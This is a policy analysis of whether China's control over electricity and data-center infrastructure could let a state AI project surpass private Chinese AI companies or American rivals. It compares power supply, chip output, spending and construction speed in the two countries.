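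## Whether control of power would let a state project overtake China's private AI companies

The Chinese government has no publicly known project of its own to train the country's best AI model. It has state-owned data centers, several research laboratories and, reportedly, a plan to build far more computing capacity. Private companies build the leading models, and most of the evidence suggests they are short of chips rather than electricity.

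### The 2 trillion yuan plan

Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported in June 2026 that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years. The state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them. Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds. The total excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

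Two trillion yuan over five years is 400 billion a year. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure, or about 127 billion a year, so the state plan would be roughly three times as large as one big private company's. At Epoch AI's cost ratio for the Ulanqab campus, it would pay for

$295 billion ÷ $38 billion per GW ≈ 7.8 GW

of computing equipment. With cooling and other overhead, these data centers would draw about 9.3 gigawatts. The wind and solar plants China added in 2025 alone should produce more than seven times that on average.

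Finding the chips would be much harder. At the same ratio, 7.8 gigawatts corresponds to about 4.3 million H100-equivalents. 80% of that is 3.5 million, or four years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate. Huawei's production should grow and other Chinese companies make accelerators too, but the plan would still take a large share of the chips that private companies want. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* also warns that domestic chip production could cause the plan to miss its 2028 target for linking the data centers.

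The government does not appear to have adopted the plan. Bloomberg's sources described it as being in early discussions, and official documents since then don't match it:

- On July 31, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi forecast 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks in 2026–2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Jiang said that companies would provide most of it and that there would be plenty of room for private investors.

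- In September, the industry ministry's five-year communications plan set a target of 3.8 trillion yuan for information infrastructure. The Chinese government gives 3.7 trillion for the previous five years, so this is hardly a surge.

- In October, a Chinese government plan for digital development supported the national computing network, but the published summary contains no budget.

The July forecast doesn't rule out the draft, because state-owned operators such as China Mobile and China Telecom are companies too, and they could supply half of the 4 trillion. But a program funded mainly by companies is quite different from one funded mainly by government bonds, and an 80% quota for Chinese technology appears in none of these documents.

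### Sugon 8000

The most prominent state-backed AI cluster is Sugon 8000, in the central city of Zhengzhou. Its maker, Sugon, grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (陈, 2026) reports that the company completed the cluster on July 10, 2026. It has 100,000 accelerators, using chips from Hygon and other Chinese suppliers, and handles both high-precision scientific computing and the lower-precision calculations that AI models need. Zhengzhou isn't in any of the eight hubs, so the cluster is outside East Data, West Computing.

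Sugon 8000 reached full load within a week and averaged more than 150,000 jobs a day, according to 人民日报's *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用 “超级大脑”运转起来* (2026), a People's Daily report. If every accelerator ran around the clock, the average job used at most

100,000 × 24 h ÷ 150,000 = 16 accelerator-hours.

Training a leading model takes millions of GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million, on Nvidia chips, for its V3 model in 2024. An average can hide a few very large jobs, and 陈 reports that more than 70 applications have run on 10,000 accelerators at once. Still, the figures describe a shared service with many small customers. Wang and Ma (2026), in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*, list those customers as research institutions, universities, companies and individuals.

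Li reports that the cluster could meet 5–10% of China's demand for tokens if it ran only inference. That would be a large share for one building, but other data centers would still have to meet at least 90% of the demand.

Sugon has started a second 100,000-accelerator system with a Beijing institute that applies AI to science. Both systems could become the basis for a state AI project. A government that can fill a machine with 150,000 small jobs a day can also reserve it for one large job, though researchers across China would then lose access to it.

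### State laboratories and telecom operators

The best-known state-backed AI laboratories are Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They were once near the front of AI development. In 2021 Pengcheng and Huawei trained PanGu-α, a model with 200 billion parameters, on 2,048 Ascend chips. That same year, the Beijing academy released Wudao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, more than any other model announced at the time.

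Neither laboratory kept its lead, and some of the researchers moved to companies. Tang Jie, who led Wudao, co-founded the AI company Zhipu. Yang Zhilin, who also worked on Wudao, later founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Pengcheng's director, Gao Wen, now promotes the national computing network. Gao told Chinese government media that the network should make computing as convenient to use as electricity.

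The telecom operators have much more money. China Mobile plans to spend over 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) on computing in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *China Mobile Plans 2027 Computing Outlay Above 100 Billion Yuan* (2026). The company began building three data center parks in 2026, which should provide 1.5 gigawatts. Two more projects in 2027 would bring its planned gigawatt-scale parks to seven.

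China Daily reports that China Mobile has contracts for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers. Filling 7 gigawatts with accelerators would cost about $266 billion at Epoch AI's ratio, or 18 times the 2027 budget. China Mobile therefore probably expects to supply buildings, power and connections for much of this capacity, while customers bring their own chips. It would then be more a supplier to private AI companies than a competitor.

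The company's general manager, Chen Yangfan, said it would develop Chinese technology "from chips to models" and invest in AI and chip companies. China Telecom announced in 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips. Neither operator's models have been nearly as influential as DeepSeek's or Alibaba's.

### Whose computing the leading companies use

| Company | Main models | Computing |
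|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | Its own cloud, with sites in Ulanqab and elsewhere |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Its own cloud and rented sites, probably including VNET's Ulanqab campus |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Nvidia chips bought by its parent, a hedge fund, at first; now planning a gigawatt site in Ulanqab |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Reportedly rents or seeks to rent Nvidia chips in China and Europe |

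Moonshot is the most revealing case because it has a leading model but no large cloud business. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that the company stopped accepting new subscribers for Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that in November the company was looking for remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe.

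Moonshot's main shortage appears to be chips, because a company short of electricity would be unlikely to look for it in Europe, where power is expensive. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had also signed a deal for 32 servers inside China with chips that American rules ban from sale there. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover only 256 accelerators, worth about $10 million at Epoch AI's price. If the report is right, Moonshot took a legal risk for very few chips by the standards of a leading laboratory.

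The hubs have mostly served private companies rather than displaced them. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Meituan and ByteDance all base data operations in Zhongwei, according to Xinhua. A local official, Meng Fanzhen, said computing facilities there support the training and inference of 13 large AI models and serve more than 4,900 companies. Hohhot and Ulanqab signed 13 projects worth 136.1 billion yuan at a conference in August 2026, and Li lists ByteDance's cloud business among the partners. These accounts come from state media, which would be unlikely to report that a private company had lost its site to a state one. But no leading AI company is publicly known to have lost a site this way.

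Private companies rely on local governments for land rights and on state-owned companies for grid connections and data cables. They depend on the state much less for accelerators, software and researchers. So the government could stop a private laboratory fairly easily, but replacing it would be much harder.

### Three ways to use the state's control

| Route | Instruments | Precedent | Likely cost |
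|---|---|---|---|
| Rent computing to private companies | Telecom operators, the national marketplace, vouchers | China Mobile's data centers in Zhongwei | Capital for data centers, and losses if they sit idle |
| Put a state project first | Early grid connections, protection from power cuts, first claim on chips | Sugon 8000, in part | About $38 billion per gigawatt, and fewer chips for private companies |
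| Withhold power and permits from competitors | Energy conservation reviews, licenses, grid connections | The 2021 shutdown of Bitcoin mines | Slower progress at China's best AI companies |

#### Renting computing to private companies

This route is closest to current policy, which relies on market trading through the national computing network. Shanghai is adding platforms for particular industries, under rules the Chinese government published. Distance should be a minor obstacle, since the government reports that network delays from every province to the eight hubs had fallen below 20 milliseconds by the end of 2025.

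Existing offers mostly suit small customers. New users of the state-backed network that includes Sugon 8000 get 200 free accelerator-hours, equivalent to running an eight-chip server for 25 hours. That is enough to test a model but far too little to train one like Kimi K3. A company such as Moonshot would need thousands of accelerators in one place for months, with software its engineers can use. Sugon 8000 opened in the same month that Moonshot turned away subscribers and evidently didn't solve the problem, though that may be because it was full.

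If the state did offer large blocks of good computing capacity, smaller laboratories would benefit most, because Alibaba and ByteDance already have their own clouds. The policy could change which private company leads without putting a state laboratory ahead of any of them. The government's main financial risk would be idle equipment. A gigawatt campus costs about $7.6 billion a year in capital, so renting out only half would waste about $3.8 billion a year.

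#### Putting a state project first

Protection from power rationing, as a national key project, is a smaller advantage than it sounds. Suppose a private campus lost all its power for ten days, about as long as Sichuan's factory closures in 2022, while the state project kept running. The private campus would lose

10 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.7%

of its computing for the year. That would be painful, especially in the middle of a training run, but it would not decide which laboratory builds the better model.

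An earlier grid connection could matter much more, since a private company with a gigawatt of idle accelerators would lose about $7.6 billion for each year it waited. But grid companies have often built substations early for private data centers too, and priority would help a state project only if there were a queue for connections.

The project would also need chips equivalent to 557,000 H100s, nearly two-thirds of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The government could probably get these chips by pressing Huawei to supply the state first. That would hurt private competitors more than any decision about electricity, because they couldn't easily replace the chips. Sugon 8000 is only a partial precedent, because Sugon built it for shared use rather than to beat private companies.

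#### Withholding power and permits

China has shown that it can shut down a computing industry. In 2021 it banned Bitcoin mining, in which computers compete to process transactions and earn new coins. Officials in Sichuan ordered power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within days. Chinese miners had provided almost half of the world's Bitcoin computing that spring, and by July their recorded share was zero. But researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that covert mining had brought the share back to about a fifth by September.

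A gigawatt AI campus would be much harder to hide than a Bitcoin mine. It also needs approvals that Beijing can delay without announcing a ban. The Information reported slower licenses for companies that build in the wrong places, which suggests that officials have already used this pressure. But the reported aim was to monitor companies more closely, and nothing suggests that officials meant to help a state laboratory.

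The biggest difference from Bitcoin mining is that Beijing considers AI essential, whereas it saw mining as useless. Cutting power to Alibaba or DeepSeek would weaken the companies China relies on to compete with the United States. It would also give them a reason to move more work to rented chips abroad, where Chinese officials have less control over it. Local governments that have spent years attracting those companies would also object.

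In a milder and more plausible version, officials could approve a project on the condition that it uses Chinese chips or makes some of its capacity available to the state. Provinces already do something similar by offering half-price power only to data centers with Chinese chips. So far, China has used cheap electricity to influence what private companies buy, and there is little sign that it has used electricity to push them out of AI.

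### Foreign cloud companies in China

The government can restrict how foreign cloud companies operate through licenses alone. Cloud computing counts as a telecommunications service in China, and foreign providers have generally had to work through Chinese partners that hold the licenses. A local company operates Amazon's cloud region in Zhongwei, and a subsidiary of VNET, which owns the Ulanqab campus, operates Microsoft's cloud in China. A pilot that began in 2024 allows fully foreign-owned data centers in Beijing, Hainan, Shenzhen and parts of Shanghai, but it didn't include the western hubs.

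Companies must also keep some kinds of data in China and pass security reviews before sending other kinds abroad. American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of Chinese data centers, whoever runs them, and AI services for the Chinese public must register with the government. As a result, foreign companies are not serious competitors for a state AI project inside China, and the government wouldn't need to restrict their electricity to hold them back.

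### Why a surplus weakens the state's leverage

Priority access to power helps most when power is scarce. This weakens the argument that China's large electricity supply would help a state project beat private Chinese companies, because those companies can use the same supply.

A private company with 200,000 H100-equivalents would need about 431 megawatts, assuming the Ulanqab campus's ratio of power to chips and a PUE of 1.2. The table shows what happens if the state reduces the company's power supply.

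| Power available | H100-equivalents the company can run |
|---|---|
| 600 MW | 200,000 |
| 500 MW | 200,000 |
| 431 MW | 200,000 |
| 300 MW | 139,000 |

Officials could give a state project 169 of the company's original 600 megawatts without shutting down any accelerators, so the transfer would not slow the company. To give the state project an advantage, they would have to cut the company's supply below what its chips need, even if there was enough electricity for both.

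Even when electricity is plentiful, the government can keep it from a company by refusing a grid connection. But that decision is harder to defend politically than rationing in a real shortage, when officials can say that hospitals or a national project must come first. During a surplus, they would have to explain why a successful company was getting none of the extra power, or hide the decision behind slow paperwork.

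Competition among provinces makes it even harder to withhold power from a company. If officials in Ningxia delay its project, Inner Mongolia or Xinjiang may welcome it, so Beijing would need all of them to cooperate. Beijing's one useful choke point is the NDRC's review of the largest projects, assuming that the review covers data centers. A company could try to avoid it by building several smaller sites, which would work well enough for inference but make it harder to train a single large model.

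The state would have more leverage in places where many large projects compete for limited grid capacity. Ulanqab could become one, since companies have secured about 10 gigawatts of projects there. The state's leverage could also grow nationally later in the decade if the experts at State Grid's research institute are right that power supplies will tighten. If China has abundant power, the claim that controlling it would give a state project a decisive advantage therefore depends on where and in which years private companies would run short.

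### Could a state project win anyway?

The best argument for a state project is that it could concentrate chips. Chinese accelerators are spread across many companies and local governments, and much of the state's capacity is in sites too small for a leading training run. If the government put half of Huawei's 2026 output at one site, the cluster would have about 440,000 H100-equivalents, 3.6 times the estimated capacity of the Ulanqab campus. No private Chinese company could easily buy that many Chinese chips in a year.

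The state could also wait longer for a return than private companies can. The reported 2 trillion yuan plan would use government bonds that typically mature in more than ten years. Accelerators will be out of date long before the government repays the debt, but a government can accept losses that would alarm a private company's investors.

Bloomberg reports that the plan would reach at least 5 trillion yuan with the power grid included, so officials could also coordinate the construction of transmission lines, power plants and data centers. Better scheduling might help too. Cao Zhiguang of Sugon's Henan subsidiary told Chinese government media that shifting work between computing centers had raised utilization across their network from less than 50% to full load. Cao's company sells the scheduling system, but even part of that improvement would help when chips are scarce.

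However, a state project would start without the people who build China's best models. Some researchers would probably join for the salary, the huge cluster or patriotic reasons. But private companies overtook the laboratories that had state backing and large models in 2021. Those companies also learn from millions of users, and Moonshot loses customers when Kimi gives bad answers. A state laboratory that trains a mediocre model may still satisfy the officials who fund it, particularly if they judge the model by its size or by how much Chinese technology it uses.

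Local rivalry could scatter the chips that the project is meant to concentrate. A Chinese government plan calls for at least one cluster of 10,000 accelerators at Chongqing's base in Xinjiang, and other provinces will want their share of any national program. Spreading new data centers across ten provinces would satisfy more officials than building one huge campus, but it would be much worse for training a leading model.

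The hardware would probably also be mixed. By May 2026, Chinese authorities had cleared nine types of AI chips from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and other domestic companies for security-sensitive uses. An 80% quota for Chinese technology would support all these suppliers, but engineers would have to adapt their software to each type of chip or keep the types apart. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips suggests that such a quota could make training much harder, although Meituan's more recent success, if its account is accurate, suggests that training on Chinese chips is getting easier.

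Giving a state project priority for power alone would therefore probably not put it ahead of the private companies. Giving it priority for chips might, if the government concentrated them at one site and recruited an excellent team. The easiest way to get such a team would be to hand the cluster to a company that already has one, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot. That would strengthen China's national effort, but a private company would still be building the model.

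## Whether control of power would let China overtake foreign rivals, and whether Western states could copy it

Beijing can slow a private Chinese company by withholding electricity, but it can't do the same to OpenAI or Google. Electricity could put China ahead of American companies only if US power shortages were severe enough to outweigh those companies' lead in chips.

### The "electron gap"

OpenAI calls the difference between Chinese and American power supplies the "electron gap". According to Yew and Wen, the company warned that the United States can't keep its lead in AI while the gap lasts and regulation delays new power plants. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds some of the largest American data centers, has called electricity the key limit on AI growth. He predicts that China will eventually have far more computing power than the rest of the world, partly because it adds generating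 capacity so quickly. China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025.

The argument that control of power would let China overtake foreign rivals depends more on how quickly countries can add supply than on how much they have in total. American companies can buy chips from Nvidia, but a transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight years to build, according to the International Energy Agency, and waiting times for important grid components have doubled in three years. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing.

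OpenAI and Musk would both gain from faster permits, so their warnings should be discounted somewhat. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it was more accurate to call the company short of power than short of chips, according to Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China. His remark is harder to dismiss, since companies don't usually like to admit that they can't use what they have bought. After touring Chinese AI sites in 2025, Ma wrote that people there considered energy a "solved problem", Fortune (2025) reported.

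Ma thinks the United States has good chips but too little power to run them, while China has the power but needs more of it for each unit of computing. The dispute is over whether a shortage of power is worse than a shortage of good chips.

### How much power American data centers need

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, made the standard estimate of American demand in 2024. It found that data centers used 176 billion kWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and projected 325–580 billion by 2028. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* forecasts 366 billion kWh for 2025 and 728 billion for 2030. Consumption is unlikely to have doubled between 2023 and 2025, so S&P probably counts more facilities. Its forecast implies extra demand of

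(728 − 366) billion kWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 41 GW

on average over five years. That equals about 8% of what the United States generated in 2025. It would be easy for China to absorb, but American demand barely grew for two decades, and utilities are out of practice.

Estimates for AI alone are higher than one would expect from these totals. The AI company Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) extends current trends to 100 gigawatts by 2030. At full load all year, 100 gigawatts would use 876 billion kWh, more than S&P expects all American data centers to use. Running the equipment below full load would narrow the gap, but the 100-gigawatt figure would still be near the top of what S&P's forecast allows.

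### What the 28% figure measures

By August 2026, American data center developers had asked utilities for more than 1,066 gigawatts of power. Wood Mackenzie estimates that they will get only about 28% of that, according to Techstrong IT. CoStar News' *Power system development seen lagging far behind data center project demand* (2026) attributes the shortfall to delays in permitting and equipment.

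That explanation is incomplete, because developers often apply to several utilities for the same project and build only one. The requests also add up to nearly as much as every power plant in the United States can produce. The part that Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to supply is

1,066 GW × 28% ≈ 298 GW.

This is close to the 303 gigawatts of high-confidence commitments that Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026) counted in the first quarter, and about three times what AI might need by 2030. The 28% figure therefore reflects many speculative applications, and doesn't mean that nearly three-quarters of real demand will go without power. Utilities have responded to speculative applications by asking for larger deposits and reviewing projects more strictly.

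Hertz-Shargel and Seiple of Wood Mackenzie write in *Breaking the speed limit* (2026) that companies may have to wait up to ten years for the grid to expand as much as they need. Those that won't wait can pay extra for their own power plants or accept a connection that the utility may interrupt.

Evidence that the grid has already slowed new projects is mixed. Munis (2026) reported in *A bend in the trajectory* that developers added only 25 gigawatts of plans in the last quarter of 2025, about half the earlier pace. But Wood Mackenzie later reported that developers added 36 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2026, a 19% fall, which implies about 44 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025. If the two counts cover the same things, Wood Mackenzie has revised the earlier figure upward and the slowdown was much milder than it first looked.

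The shortage also varies by region. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but can't deliver it to them. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) finds local problems rather than a national shortage. Wholesale power prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor that attributes up to a quarter of the increase to data centers.

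Yutong Ma's *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) compared American counties from 2010 to 2024. It estimated that new generating capacity rose sharply about three years after a county's first data center opened, which is roughly how long a large power plant takes to build. The range of uncertainty for that year includes zero, so the lag is plausible but not established.

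### The case that the shortage is overstated

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) gives the fullest argument against the electron gap. American power supply stayed flat for decades because demand did, and real electricity prices barely moved. The industry hasn't tried to grow, so it should have many cheap ways to add supply. Epoch AI assumes that AI will need 100 gigawatts by 2030 and looks at where that power could come from.

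| Source | Epoch AI's estimate through 2030 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | More than 200 GW from two manufacturers | They sell most of their turbines outside the US |
| Solar | 200 GW of panels, worth about 40 GW to data centers | Nights, land and slow grid connections |
| Data centers that cut demand at peak hours | About 76 GW | Operators have to accept interruptions |

The third source works because utilities build for the few hours when demand is highest. If data centers cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, during those peak hours, the existing grid could serve about 76 gigawatts of them. The cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours a year.

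Gas looks less plentiful after an adjustment for exports. The plans of GE Vernova and Siemens imply roughly 112 and 134 gigawatts of turbines for 2026–2030. American buyers provide about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's, and grid planners count on about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at peak:

(112 × 40% + 134 × 20%) × 80% ≈ 57 GW.

Solar brings the supply to 97 gigawatts. If AI gets half of that, data centers would need to free up the remaining 51 gigawatts or so they require by cutting demand at peak hours. That is two-thirds of what such cuts are estimated to free up, and nobody has tested the estimate on anything like that scale. The total is within reach, but AI companies would probably also have to outbid other turbine buyers.

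Data center developers seem willing to buy their own power plants. Gas turbine orders reached 51 gigawatts in 2025, the most since 2000 (S&P Global, *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000*, 2026). *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis tracks 75 gigawatts of firm orders for data center power equipment. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, forecasts that on-site plants will power more than half of each year's new data centers by 2028, although the grid still serves most new ones today. Ordered turbines can arrive late, but this is much stronger evidence than Epoch AI had in December 2025.

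Companies are willing to pay more for power because it costs them much less than chips do. Epoch AI estimates that chips in a leading American data center cost about ten times as much as power. At that ratio, tripling the price of power would raise the combined cost of chips and power by about 18%. Few companies would leave their chips idle to avoid that increase. Epoch AI concludes that obtaining power will add months rather than years to construction.

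This is a better argument against the claim that American AI will run out of power than against the claim that China has an advantage. Even a delay of a few months matters in a close race, and on-site gas plants are expensive, pollute the local air and are often unpopular. But a delay that short would not stop American companies from growing.

### Two data centers compared

Construction records show how these constraints affect actual projects. The table compares xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with Huawei's campus in Horinger. It counts time from when xAI bought its site and when Huawei's builders began clearing land, rather than from official approval.

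| | Colossus 2 | Huawei Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Start | March 2025 | October 2023 |
| First large block of power | 200 MW after 6 months | 42 MW after 20 months |
| Computing equipment in August 2026 | 946 MW | 170 MW |
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 1,112,000 | 81,000 |
| Estimated capital cost | $35.8 billion | $6.4 billion |

The later figures for Memphis come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), and the early ones come from Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Colossus 2 added an average of 56 megawatts a month, while Horinger added 5.

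The comparison makes the United States look faster than it usually is, because xAI bought an existing warehouse and is known for building faster than its competitors. Starting from empty land, the largest sites take a little under two years to begin operating, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Horinger's first building took 20 months, so China got started about as quickly but expanded much more slowly.

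Electricity may have had little to do with that. In Epoch AI's satellite images from February 2025, another building at Horinger was structurally complete except for some cooling towers, but it didn't start operating until about May 2026. Late cooling equipment or a shortage of accelerators could explain the delay of more than a year. Either would have left the building idle however much power Inner Mongolia could supply.

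The gap between the largest sites is just as wide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026. Colossus 2 is second, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is third with 824 megawatts. Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than six times what Epoch AI projects for Horinger early that year. Each estimate has about an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and an error of that size is far too small to close the gap.

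*World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reported that the energy company Envision opened a much larger campus in August, with room for a million accelerators. Its 2 gigawatts of power is a planned total. Filling the campus would take two-thirds of the chips Huawei is making in 2026, and its claimed computing capacity of a million petaflops would equal almost half of the official total for all of China. Envision has probably built a very large facility with a power supply suited to its size, which would be a real achievement, but it won't be the world's largest AI data center until the chips are installed.

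DeepSeek's gigawatt campus is even less certain. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) cited sources saying that DeepSeek and the city had not committed to the project and the company was renting a limited amount of equipment there. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* later relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek was preparing a big order of Huawei chips, which suggests that the plan has not been dropped.

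### Spending

The draft Chinese state plan would spend about $59 billion a year on data centers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. Fortune reported that by October, Amazon was planning about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Those plans total as much as $740 billion, or 12.5 times the annual cost of the Chinese plan.

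The two totals cover different things. The American one is all capital spending, so it includes data centers in other countries and Amazon's warehouses. The Chinese one leaves out private companies and the power grid. The NDRC's forecast of 4 trillion yuan for computing networks in 2026–2030 is a better match because it includes private companies. It comes to about $118 billion a year, which reduces the ratio of American to Chinese spending to about six to one.

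A dollar also buys less computing in China. By Epoch AI's estimates, each billion dollars paid for about 31,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, in the United States, and 12,700 at Horinger. Even if Horinger cost half as much as Epoch AI thinks, it would still have provided less computing per dollar. China's cheap land, labor and electricity don't make up for its expensive computing.

### How bad would the American shortage have to be?

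People who think chips matter more than power can accept that American companies are short of power, as long as China is further behind on chips. The Council on Foreign Relations says that Huawei could increase its output a hundredfold by 2027 and still not reach half of Nvidia's. That looks exaggerated. On Epoch AI's figures for 2026, a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's current output, and about a fortyfold increase would be enough if Nvidia tripled production. But no chipmaker could grow that fast, so Huawei would still fall short of half of Nvidia's output.

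Power shortages mostly limit new data centers and leave existing ones running. So suppose that the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power and China 10%, as one Epoch AI estimate has it, and that American growth stops completely. If China keeps growing by 2.8 times a year, the rate in its official figures, it catches up when

10 × 2.8^t = 72, so t ≈ 1.9 years.

For China to catch up, the United States would have to add no computing capacity for 23 months. If power shortages merely slowed American growth to a doubling every year, China would need almost six years. It would also need enough chips to keep multiplying its capacity by 2.8 each year, and its own factories can't supply them yet.

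Pooling computing could help China sooner than electricity could. *Why America Wins*, a 2025 forecast from the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which China puts two-thirds of its computing into one national project while American companies stay divided. It assumes that China has 15% of the world's computing, so the project would have 10%, against 15–20% for the leading American company. The 15% figure looks generous. ChinaTalk estimates that China can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of about 20 million worldwide.

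Two-thirds of 2.8 million is about 1.9 million, slightly more than the 1.7 million Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI. In theory, a fully pooled Chinese effort could therefore match one leading American company. But ChinaTalk's total includes chips rented in other countries, which Beijing can't move to Inner Mongolia, and the chips inside China are scattered and hard to combine.

The electron gap argument is most convincing for the 2030s. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China could well overtake the United States after 2030 if it masters the most advanced chipmaking by then and American power shortages get worse. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's plan to stack circuits vertically, which could make up for its older manufacturing process, won't produce an Ascend chip until 2030. If Chinese chips become good and plentiful, electricity could become the scarcer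 input, and China's head start in building power plants would matter far more than it does now.

### Does cheap power show in the models?

China has generated more electricity than the United States for about 15 years, but its best AI models are still slightly behind. In December 2026, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to calculate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. The gap varies with the task. In October, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Neither comparison covers models that American companies have built but not released.

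Three months is surprisingly little, because China's sevenfold disadvantage amounts to about 20 months of growth if global computing capacity multiplies by 3.3 a year. Something other than chips and electricity must be offsetting most of that disadvantage.

Better algorithms are one candidate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had assumed. Horinger can perform about 8 × 10^19 16-bit operations per second. If a training run used 40% of that speed, it would take

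10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^19 × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 million seconds, or 36 days.

At 20%, it would take 72 days. Huawei's campus could therefore train a model on this scale in a few months at most with the power and chips it already has, so one training run doesn't require a gigawatt campus.

Extra computing is more useful for the work that comes before a final training run. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run. More computing lets researchers test more ideas, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Algorithmic progress therefore weakens the link between power and model quality but doesn't eliminate it. It also gives China a cheaper way to follow, because good ideas, unlike chips, spread through papers and people who change jobs.

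Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a disputed explanation for the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing it on an industrial scale. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. According to Reuters, one American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

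A three-month gap can't settle that argument, since a company could be three months behind whether it copied quickly or did good research of its own. But distillation is much more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. A company can't train on the outputs of a model that nobody has built, and American companies can restrict access to their best models. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on distillation, extra electricity would bring China closer to the leading companies but not past them.

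Beijing may not be trying to build the most advanced AI. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, a statement to a US House committee, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful tool rather than build artificial general intelligence. Abundant power suits that goal better, because using AI in every factory and office takes a great deal of inference, which weaker chips handle fairly well.

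### What governments control

China's government controls power and land more directly than the American or French governments do, but the difference is larger in some areas than in others.

| | China | United States | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid owners | State companies | Mostly private utilities; some public ones | State-owned EDF and other mostly public investors |
| Grid planning | NDRC, provinces and grid companies | Utilities, regional grid operators and state regulators | National grid company RTE, with approval from a regulator |
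| Permits | Provinces and cities; Beijing for the largest projects | Mostly states, counties and cities | Mayors, and prefects appointed by the central government |
| Land | State or village collectives own it | Mostly private; large federal holdings | Mostly private; the state can buy it compulsorily |
| Courts | Rarely stop a project Beijing supports | Can block permits | Can suspend or cancel permits |
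| Emergency powers | Officials ration users by list | The energy secretary can order plants to run | The grid company can cut off areas in turn |

All three countries have power plants at data centers, but these plants matter most in the United States, where they replace a grid connection that would otherwise take years.

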